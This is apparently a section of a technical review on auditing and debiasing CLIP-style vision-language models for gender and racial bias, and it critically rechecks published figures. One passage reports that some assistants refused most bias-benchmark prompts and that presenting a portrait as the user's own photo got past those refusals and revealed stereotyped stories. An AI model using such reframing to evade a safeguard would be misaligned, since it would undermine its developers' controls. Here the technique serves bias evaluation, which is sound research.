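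Al Sahili and colleagues report that strongly gendered languages consistently increase bias. They give an average gender skew on crime words of 2.21 for CAPIVARA-CLIP in the three gendered languages, but the average in their detailed table is 0.51, barely above the 0.44 for the three genderless languages. For NLLB-CLIP, the table's averages are 0.83 for the gendered languages and 0.32 for the genderless ones. The gendered average is higher only because of Slovenian (2.12). French, also a gendered language, has the second-lowest score of all ten languages (0.06).

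They also argue that NLLB-CLIP carries English gender stereotypes into genderless languages. But the model's gender skew for crime words is only 0.07 in English, so it has hardly any English skew to carry over for these words. The skew is higher in all three genderless languages, at 0.11 in Turkish, 0.26 in Finnish and 0.59 in Farsi.

An auditor could test the effect of grammatical gender by comparing the masculine and feminine forms of the same prompt within one language, using the same photographs and model. Several translations of each prompt would also help, because with only one, a difference between the Spanish and Finnish results may come from the translator's choice of word for "criminal".

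## Testing a model after debiasing

Few organisations can afford to retrain a CLIP-style model, so most debiasing methods leave the encoders unchanged and adjust the vectors they produce. The adjusted model needs a new audit, because a change that balances one attribute on one list of words may not reduce bias for other attributes and words, and may increase it.

### How the methods change the scores

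Berg and colleagues put two learned vectors, called prompt tokens, in front of each query. During training, an adversary network predicts a person's gender from the similarity scores, and the tokens change until its predictions are poor. Another objective keeps captions matched to their pictures.

Projection, the method of Chuang and colleagues, needs no training photographs. In its simplest form, it finds a direction *u* of length 1 that separates prompts about men from prompts about women and removes it from the text vector *t*. The similarity to an image vector *v* becomes

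$$
(t-(t\cdot u)\,u)\cdot v=t\cdot v-(t\cdot u)(u\cdot v)
$$

After projection removes the gender direction *u*, an image's position along *u* no longer affects its rank, but hair or clothing that the model encodes in other directions still does. Removing *u* can even increase a gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *u* raises men's average score for a prompt by 0.004 and everything else raises women's by 0.003. The original gap is 0.001 in favour of men, and after projection it is 0.003 in favour of women.

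DeAR, by Seth and colleagues, adds a learned correction, or residual, to each image vector so that a classifier can no longer read the person's race, gender or age from it. SANER (short for "societal attribute neutralizer") trains a small layer on top of the text encoder to place a neutral prompt equally far from its "female" and "male" versions. It does not change prompts that name a group.

### A gender fix and its effect on race

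Hamidieh and colleagues' So-B-IT audit included DebiasCLIP, a model debiased for gender with Berg and colleagues' method. Of the four models audited, DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Compared with OpenAI's model, it had a smaller gender gap among White people for "ambitious" and "rich", but it matched White people of both genders more strongly with such words. It linked "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men even more closely than OpenAI's model did.

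The audit does not prove that debiasing caused these differences. It compares DebiasCLIP, a ViT-B/16, with an OpenAI ViT-B/32, not with the same model before debiasing. The gender result may also make DebiasCLIP look less biased than it is, because Hamidieh and colleagues searched FairFace's training split, which Berg and colleagues used to train their tokens.

Berg and colleagues compared one ViT-B/16 before and after debiasing it for gender. Racial MaxSkew, which measures how over-represented the most favoured group is, fell by 40%, from 0.55 to about 0.33. But gender skew fell by 69% in that test, the same reduction as in the version trained without the caption-matching objective, so the test may have used that version. Its retrieval on Flickr photographs was 25% worse. Partly random rankings look less biased on every attribute, so some of the drop in racial skew may come from damage to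 the model. The version that preserved retrieval cut gender skew by 52%.

Race and gender share parts of the CLIP vector, so debiasing for one is likely to affect the other. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) picked out the 100 entries of a 512-number CLIP vector that best predicted each attribute. Gender and race shared 37 of them, against about 20 expected by chance. Age and race shared only 20, so the evidence of overlap is weaker for that pair. When the team removed five race directions from the vectors, a simple classifier's accuracy on race fell from 71% to 27%, and its accuracy on gender did not change. Removing ten race directions also cut accuracy on gender, from 95% to 68%.

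Debiasing a model for several attributes at once can reduce bias less than debiasing it for each one separately. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) trained a module that subtracts an estimated bias from both image and text vectors. When trained for one attribute at a time, the module lowered FairFace MaxSkew from 0.22 to 0.08 for gender, from 0.53 to 0.35 for race and from 0.66 to 0.61 for age. When trained for all three together, it reached about 0.10, 0.47 and 0.65 (the first two figures are derived from the paper's combined scores). Joint training therefore kept most of the improvement for gender but only about a third of it for race.

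### Three methods in *Data Matters Most*

Al Sahili and colleagues applied projection to all six of their checkpoints, but learned tokens and SANER only to the four OpenCLIP ones. They excluded OpenAI's models from the latter tests on the grounds that these were "closed-weight". However, OpenAI published the weights, and Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on one of those models.

The table shows some of the results for the crime probe. Skew here is the relative gap between groups, not MaxSkew.

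| Model and photographs | Method | Gender skew | Race skew | People given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/32, FairFace | Projection | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
| OpenAI L/14, FairFace | Projection | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |
| OpenAI L/14, PATA | Projection | 0.20 → 3.47 | 1.54 → 4.76 | 5% → 8% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-2B, FairFace | Projection | 2.65 → 0.79 | 4.02 → 6.84 | 3% → 14% |
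| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-2B, FairFace | Learned tokens | 2.65 → 1.96 | 4.02 → 6.64 | 3% → 3% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-2B, FairFace | SANER | 2.65 → 1.92 | 4.02 → 2.93 | 3% → 3% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, LAION-400M, FairFace | SANER | 2.18 → 2.84 | 2.76 → 1.85 | 3% → 4% |

Projection lowered gender skew in nine of the 12 combinations of checkpoint and image set, but it raised racial skew in nine and the share of people given a crime label in all 12.

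In the first row, projection narrowed the gender gap but increased the share of both men and women given a crime label. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the rates rose from about 5% for one gender and 11% for the other to about 27% and 30%. Anyone who read only the gender score would miss this increase. The harmless labels may explain it. If they name races and genders, as OpenAI's did, projection removes much of what made them fit, so the model chooses crime labels more often.

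Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that learned tokens and SANER reduce racial skew in OpenCLIP more reliably than projection does. In their table, however, racial skew rose with the tokens in six of eight cases on crime words and six of eight on communion words. SANER lowered racial skew on crime words for all four OpenCLIP models on FairFace, but for only one of the four on PATA. The researchers call SANER the only method that consistently reduces racial skew on agency words, yet that skew rose with SANER in six of eight cases.

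The rates for negative trait words need rechecking before anyone relies on them. In six pairs of rows that describe different models, methods or image sets, both rows have the same rates for negative communion and negative agency to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. The crime rates contain no such repeats.

### Training and testing on FairFace

Researchers train many debiasing methods on FairFace's training split and then measure MaxSkew on its validation split. The two splits contain different photographs but share the same source, cropping and annotators. A good score shows that a method works on new FairFace pictures, but it may not work as well on a company's archive, which is unlikely to resemble them.

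Berg and colleagues' tokens, trained on FairFace, cut gender MaxSkew by 69% on that dataset and by 37% on UTKFace. But NDKL, which takes rank order into account, rose by 17% on UTKFace. The UTKFace test left little room for improvement because the original model scored only 0.034, close to the score of a random order.

A test can also be circular if it reuses words from training. Ten of the 33 adjectives in Berg and colleagues' test had also appeared in training. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* compares methods on four kinds of prompt, all with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, and measures gender MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace images.

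| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 | 0.338 |
| Learned tokens | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.287 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | Not reported |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |

The tokens nearly halved the skew for adjectives, the kind of word they were trained on, but barely changed it for occupations and activities. Projection made the skew much worse for the stereotype prompts, raising it to 0.520. This is equivalent to an 84–16 gender split, compared with 70–30 for the original model.

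DebiasLens, the method introduced in the 2026 paper, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a longer list of mostly inactive "neurons" and then rebuilds the vector from that list. The team switches off neurons that respond to one group and blends the rebuilt vector with the original. For the image encoder, the team trained the autoencoder on FairFace, used the dataset's labels to choose the neurons, compared FairFace scores to set the blend proportions, and tested the result on FairFace as well.

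As a control for the image encoder, the same paper also tested switching off random neurons. With the chosen blend, this gave a gender MaxSkew of 0.141, compared with 0.139 for switching off the gender neurons. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from passing the vectors through the autoencoder rather than from switching off the gender neurons. Switching off the age neurons did have a specific effect, lowering age skew to 0.83, compared with 0.96 for random neurons. At full strength, with none of the original vector left, it also raised racial skew to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for random neurons.

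### Whole scenes and accuracy

More recent evaluations add photographs of whole scenes and tests of ordinary accuracy. The next table combines ViT-B/16 results from Zhang and colleagues and from *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*. The methods that learn from photographs used FairFace for training. CLIP-clip deletes the vector entries most closely tied to the attribute.

| Method | Gender, FairFace | Gender, UTKFace | Gender, FACET | Age, FACET | ImageNet accuracy (gender version) |
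|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 0.744 | 68.3% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 0.742 | 68.0% |
| Projection | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 0.635 | 65.1% |
| Joint removal (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 0.738 | 68.1% |
| Reward gating | 0.082 | 0.030 | 0.114 | 0.742 | 70.3% |

Joint removal cut gender skew by more than 60% on both sets of cropped faces, but by only 7% on FACET's scenes. This looks like a failure to generalise, though the target shares could also explain the small reduction. If FACET's pool held three men for every woman and the target was half women, a ranking unrelated to gender would have a skew of 0.41, and no method could get far below that without favouring women.

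Reward gating pushes the results towards equal numbers from each group. For each query about people, it briefly retrains the text encoder, rewarding a balanced mix among the top 1,024 candidates, and then resets it. MaxSkew@1000 is calculated from almost the same pictures, so the method optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Even so, reward gating hardly changed age skew on FACET, which the paper attributes to signs of age being hard to see in distant or partly hidden faces.

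The ImageNet test mostly measured the model's accuracy with debiasing off, because the gate switched debiasing on for only 0.1% of ImageNet queries, compared with more than 99% of queries on UTKFace and FACET. With debiasing on for every query, accuracy fell from 70% to 54%. Most of the apparent gain over the original model came from using a larger CLIP model as a guide. With a guide of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%.

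Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that FairFace and PATA cannot show whether debiasing makes a model worse at a task, because they have labels for people's attributes but not for a task. The team tested retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K, and classification on FACET and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They also scored combinations of gender with skin tone or age. On COCO, learned tokens lowered the MaxSkew for gender and skin tone only from 0.134 to 0.128, while the share of searches that returned the right picture in the top five fell from 84% to 77%.

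Lian and colleagues blame training on faces for the poor results of several methods on full-body pictures. The evidence is mixed, because one of those methods, FairerCLIP, reached 0.102 on COCO, almost the same as their own method's 0.101. Their method, which needs no photographs, kept more of the accuracy, at 81%. On FACET, the largest gender gap in recognising any occupation fell only from 49.8 to 47.5 points.

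### Prompts that name a group on purpose

Someone who searches for "a female doctor" wants the model to use gender. Calibrated projection is designed to make the embeddings of "male doctor" and "female doctor" match, so both searches may return the same pictures.

Debiasing a text encoder can make an image generator draw the wrong gender even when the prompt specifies one. Zhao and colleagues put debiased text encoders into Stable Diffusion XL and requested men and women in 83 occupations. The original generator drew the wrong gender 2.4% of the time, compared with 42.5% with learned tokens and 44.6% with DeAR. DeAR's errors fell almost entirely on one gender, and its neutral prompts also produced a single gender nearly every time. DeAR was designed for image vectors, so this use is outside its purpose, but the learned tokens were made for text.

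Lian and colleagues had people check 500 pictures that an older Stable Diffusion model made from the five gendered prompts its pictures matched worst. Projection lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, little better than if the model had ignored the requested gender. Their own method kept accuracy at 75% because it removes only the differences between group prompts, whereas projection also removes part of what the prompts share, such as the meaning of "doctor".

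Reward gating needs this test too. Its gate activates when a query's best match also fits prompts about demographic groups, so a search that names a gender could easily trigger it.

### A minimum re-audit

The auditor should compare the debiased model with the same checkpoint before debiasing, using the same photographs and prompts. The auditor should also publish the counts for each group, since debiasing can overshoot and turn a bias toward men into one toward women.

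| What to test | How to test it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched attributes | After a gender fix, score race, age and combinations such as Black women | Any skew or harm rate is higher than in the original model |
| A second image set | Use photographs that played no part in training or tuning, including whole scenes | The improvement appears only on the developers' own benchmark |
| Unseen words | If the method learned from trait adjectives, try occupations, activities and crime labels | Skew falls only for the training words or their synonyms |
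| Accuracy | Test retrieval and classification on pictures of people, with debiasing switched on, and report each group | Skew falls because the rankings have become less accurate |
| Named groups | Search a balanced pool for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", and repeat for race and age | The two searches return similar pictures |

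## Whether an audit score predicts bias in use

Most audits measure the similarity between CLIP's image and text vectors. An image search engine ranks pictures by that same similarity, so it uses both of CLIP's encoders. A multimodal assistant usually keeps only the image encoder, and Stable Diffusion keeps only the text encoder. For systems that keep only one encoder, the audit score describes a pairing that is no longer in the product.

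Researchers call bias in a model's vectors "intrinsic" and bias in its results on a task "extrinsic". Two studies from 2025 compared the two and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

### A correlation of 0.83 within single models

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 and Salesforce's BLIP-2, another model that matches pictures with text. They studied six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. They enlarged the Chicago Face Database by blending portraits within each group until they could draw 1,000 faces per group. They also put each word of the NRC-VAD lexicon into a neutral sentence, such as "This is the word happy."

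The intrinsic score is a version of the WEAT effect size for a single portrait. It is the portrait's mean similarity to the 25 most pleasant words minus its mean similarity to the 25 most unpleasant words, divided by the standard deviation of its similarities to all 50.

To get the extrinsic score, the team retrieved the 500 sentences that best matched the same portrait and averaged human ratings of how pleasant the sentences' words are. They then calculated Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree, over the 1,000 portraits of one group. In three other versions, they varied the query and the retrieved items. Some versions used OASIS, a set of 900 pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes that people had rated for pleasantness.

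| Search with | Retrieve | Extrinsic score | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Pleasantness of the results | 0.81 |
| Group labels, such as "Black woman" | OASIS pictures | Pleasantness of the results | 0.78 |
| OASIS pictures | Group labels | Each group's share of the results | 0.91 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant words | Portraits | Each group's share of the results | 0.78 |

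The headline average of 0.83 covers 114 analyses, but 42 of them are baselines that don't test for bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. Leaving out the baselines barely changes the average, which is 0.82 across the four versions in the table.

The models associated Black women and Black men most strongly with unpleasantness (−1.43 and −1.31) and Asian women most strongly with pleasantness (1.21). These scores appear to be standardised across the six groups, since their mean would be zero and their standard deviation one if Asian men scored 0.64. They therefore show the groups' relative positions, but not how large the gaps between them are.

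Each correlation is calculated within one group, so it does not test whether those gaps between groups carry over. If the words retrieved for every portrait of a Black woman became less pleasant by the same amount, ρ would stay the same. The correlations also compare portraits, labels or words within one model, so a buyer cannot use them to judge whether the model with the lower audit score will produce fairer results.

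Ghate and colleagues conclude that larger models pass on more bias, partly because ρ was higher for ViT-L/14 than for ViT-B/32. But ρ also rose in the pleasantness baseline, from 0.80 to as much as 0.88, so the larger model may simply rank all material by pleasantness more consistently.

### Two summaries of the same similarities

The intrinsic and extrinsic scores for a portrait both come from one list of similarities between that portrait and the words. The intrinsic score uses 50 words chosen for their extreme ratings, and the extrinsic score uses the 500 words at the top of the list. A strong correlation is therefore unsurprising. It is not guaranteed, because the top 500 might be mostly neutral words such as "forehead", with all 50 extreme words further down.

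Ghate and colleagues argue that the relationship is not trivial because it varies between groups. In BLIP-2, for instance, ρ for searches with group labels was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. That variation indicates how well one summary can substitute for the other, but it is not evidence that bias survives a change of task, because retrieval adds no processing in which the bias could be lost.

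The 0.78 for retrieving portraits with words is the most relevant result for a search company. It means a word's average association with a group is a good but imperfect guide to how often that group appears in the top results. Counting those appearances directly takes little extra work.

Researchers had already debated this question for language models. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared intrinsic and extrinsic measures across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a correlation reported in earlier work disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the two measures used different datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison with matching words in both measures.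 The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but stayed close to zero for detecting hate speech.

Ghate and colleagues compared bias in the vectors of 131 CLIP-style models with accuracy on image tasks, not with bias in the results of those tasks, so their study also leaves open whether an audit score predicts bias in use.

### Ten encoders joined to the same language model

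Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (*From Global to Local*, 2025) compared models with one another, which is closer to the choice a buyer faces. They began with 29 CLIP models that differed in architecture, amount of data and length of training, and calculated MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace for each. They also used PHASE and COCO to measure whether the right caption appeared in each model's top five equally often for each group. This measure tests for unequal accuracy rather than stereotypes.

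The results depended heavily on which pictures the researchers examined. They identified five groups of similar PHASE pictures that were common to all 29 models, and checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each group as on the whole collection.

| Pictures | Correlation with overall gender bias | Correlation with overall skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
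| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | No value |

Only the correlations for watermarked pictures were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since subsets could have as few as 100 images, and accuracy gaps measured on so few are unstable. Even so, a sports agency should not choose a model by its score on a general collection.

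To test whether bias transfers, Ramos and colleagues took ten of the CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and joined each to the same language model, Phi-3. They froze both models and trained only a small connector between them, using the same data each time. The resulting assistants captioned pictures and answered questions about them.

The researchers measured gaps between groups in answer accuracy and caption quality. For answers, they also measured how far a model exaggerated links between groups and particular answers. For captions, they measured how much more easily a classifier could predict a person's gender or skin tone from the model's captions than from human ones.

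None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after adaptation was significant, and most were weak. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in the encoder and skin-tone bias in the assistant, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). When an encoder did better on pictures of one gender, the assistant built on it did not reliably do better on that gender.

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.5 would go undetected about 70% of the time. But if transfer were usually that strong, most of the 28 coefficients should have been near 0.5. The results are therefore evidence against strong, consistent transfer, but they do not rule out a weak or occasional effect.

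Ramos and colleagues attribute the result to the models converging. For each model, they listed the similarity between every pair of pictures, then compared the lists. The average cosine similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before adaptation to 0.994 afterwards. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of positive numbers that vary little will always have a high cosine similarity. If the similarities in two unrelated models averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the cosine similarity between their lists would also be 0.994.

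The study also does not support its conclusion that bias in the encoder is largely irrelevant to the assistant. A correlation across models reflects only differences between them. If all ten encoders had the same bias and passed it on in full, the correlation would still be zero. To find that kind of transfer, researchers would have to change the encoder inside one assistant and check whether its answers differ.

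### What reaches an assistant's answers

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* includes such a test. The researchers altered the output of LLaVA-1.5's image encoder with the autoencoder method described in the section on debiasing. Before the change, the assistant's rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between pictures of men and women on 62% of prompts. This fell to 50% with no loss on a general benchmark. At full strength, the method reduced it to 41%, but the general score dropped by a fifth. The encoder's output clearly affects gendered answers, but the test does not show that an encoder's audit score predicts them.

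The encoder's contribution also seems to depend on the assistant's design. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) attributes most of CLIP's gender bias to the image encoder but most of PaliGemma 2's to the text side. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the intermediate output of one layer at a time in several assistants. Replacing layers of the language model usually affected the answers most, though in InstructBLIP the image layers had more effect when the question named no occupation. Their bias score is the probability that the assistant answers "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so it partly measures errors in recognizing gender.

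Later training can hide a bias without removing it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four assistants on generated pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. Three of the four almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing. When the prompt required a guess, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of pictures, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. They called nurses male in 33% to 58% of pictures.

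The parts of the models that process the picture often leaned towards female words in the middle layers, but this lean faded or reversed before the answer. Qwen2-VL showed a milder version of this pattern before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, so the tuning probably strengthened the pattern rather than created it. The pictures may account for some of the "male" answers, because an image generator can give a faceless figure a masculine build. Results on real photographs were similar, but they covered only nurses and construction workers.

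Refusals can hide bias from an audit. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* reports that GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts sampled from each of four older bias benchmarks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. The researchers then presented a portrait as the user's own photo and asked for something unrelated to it, such as a story about an imaginary person. The models refused none of these requests, and their responses differed with the person pictured. GPT-4o, for example, tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women.

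Across 20 assistants, bias in these stories correlated only weakly with bias in explaining technical terms and answering exam questions (correlations of −0.11 to 0.21). A bias score for an assistant's encoder is therefore unlikely to predict the assistant's bias on a given task any better. *VIGNETTE* (2025) found a similar mismatch within models, which stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people heavily yet often selected them when choosing someone for a role.

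Bias in use also depends on the user's input. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that adding example pictures of only men or only women to a prompt shifted, and sometimes reversed, the gender bias in captions and pronouns, but had no such effect on answers to questions about pictures.

### Image and video generators

The link to CLIP is easier to see in image generators, because the text encoder's output guides the whole picture. *LightFair* (2025) measured whether Stable Diffusion's text vectors for 80 occupations lay closer to pictures of men or of women, then generated 500 pictures per occupation. The larger the difference in distance, the more the generated pictures favoured one gender. However, the reference pictures came from the generator itself, so this measure is not an ordinary audit score.

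Retraining only the text encoder, and using the retrained version for the later part of the drawing process, reduced the gender bias score from 0.73 to 0.30 in version 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. A score of zero means equal numbers of men and women. Changing the text encoder is therefore an effective way to reduce the bias, but the experiment does not show how much of the bias began there. New text vectors that push "CEO" towards women could balance the pictures even if the rest of the generator caused the original skew. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) lists two other places where bias can enter: the network that draws the picture and the component that compresses it.

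CLIP still influences the images a model generates when the model also uses another text encoder. FLUX.1-dev uses both CLIP and T5, a language model from Google. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, changed only the CLIP vector and could make the model depict carpenters as women and nurses as men. The vector had to shift about twice as far for nurses, which suggests a stronger gender association.

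Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *FAIRT2V* that gender bias in generated videos comes mainly from the text encoder. They calculated how strongly CLIP associates 16 occupations with men or women, but compared these scores with generated videos for only four. In the videos, CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and nurses and teachers were mostly women, as the scores predicted. Common stereotypes predict the same result, so these four occupations cannot show that the encoder is the source of the bias.

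Small changes in wording can also produce more bias than an audit of plain job titles would suggest. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025), adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men in the generated images from 65% to 95%.

### Which uses need their own test

| Use | What an encoder audit covers | What to test in the product |
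|---|---|---|
| Image search | The ranking itself, for the same checkpoint | Real queries on the company's own archive |
| Automatic labelling | The labels chosen, if the list is the same | The full list of labels and any cut-off |
| Filtering a dataset | The similarities, but usually not the cut-off | The share of each group's pictures that the filter keeps |
| Captions and answers | What the image encoder might contribute | Finished outputs, including tasks unrelated to the person pictured |
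| Generated pictures and video | What the text encoder might contribute | The people shown for neutral prompts in varied wording |

Auditing a filter requires a different score from auditing search because filtering depends on absolute similarity. Suppose a filter keeps image-text pairs with a similarity of at least 0.28, and each group's similarities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. If one group's pictures average 0.300 and another's 0.295, the filter keeps 75% of the first and 69% of the second. An audit that subtracts each picture's similarity to a neutral prompt could miss this gap. Ghate and colleagues cite an audit by Hong and colleagues that found such filters exclude data about marginalised groups more often.

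Fine-tuning a model on a company's own images may not remove the encoder's bias. Ramos and colleagues cite Wang and Russakovsky, who found that bias from a vision model's original training can persist when the new data are scarce or biased. Companies with small datasets therefore have the most reason to test the model before and after fine-tuning.
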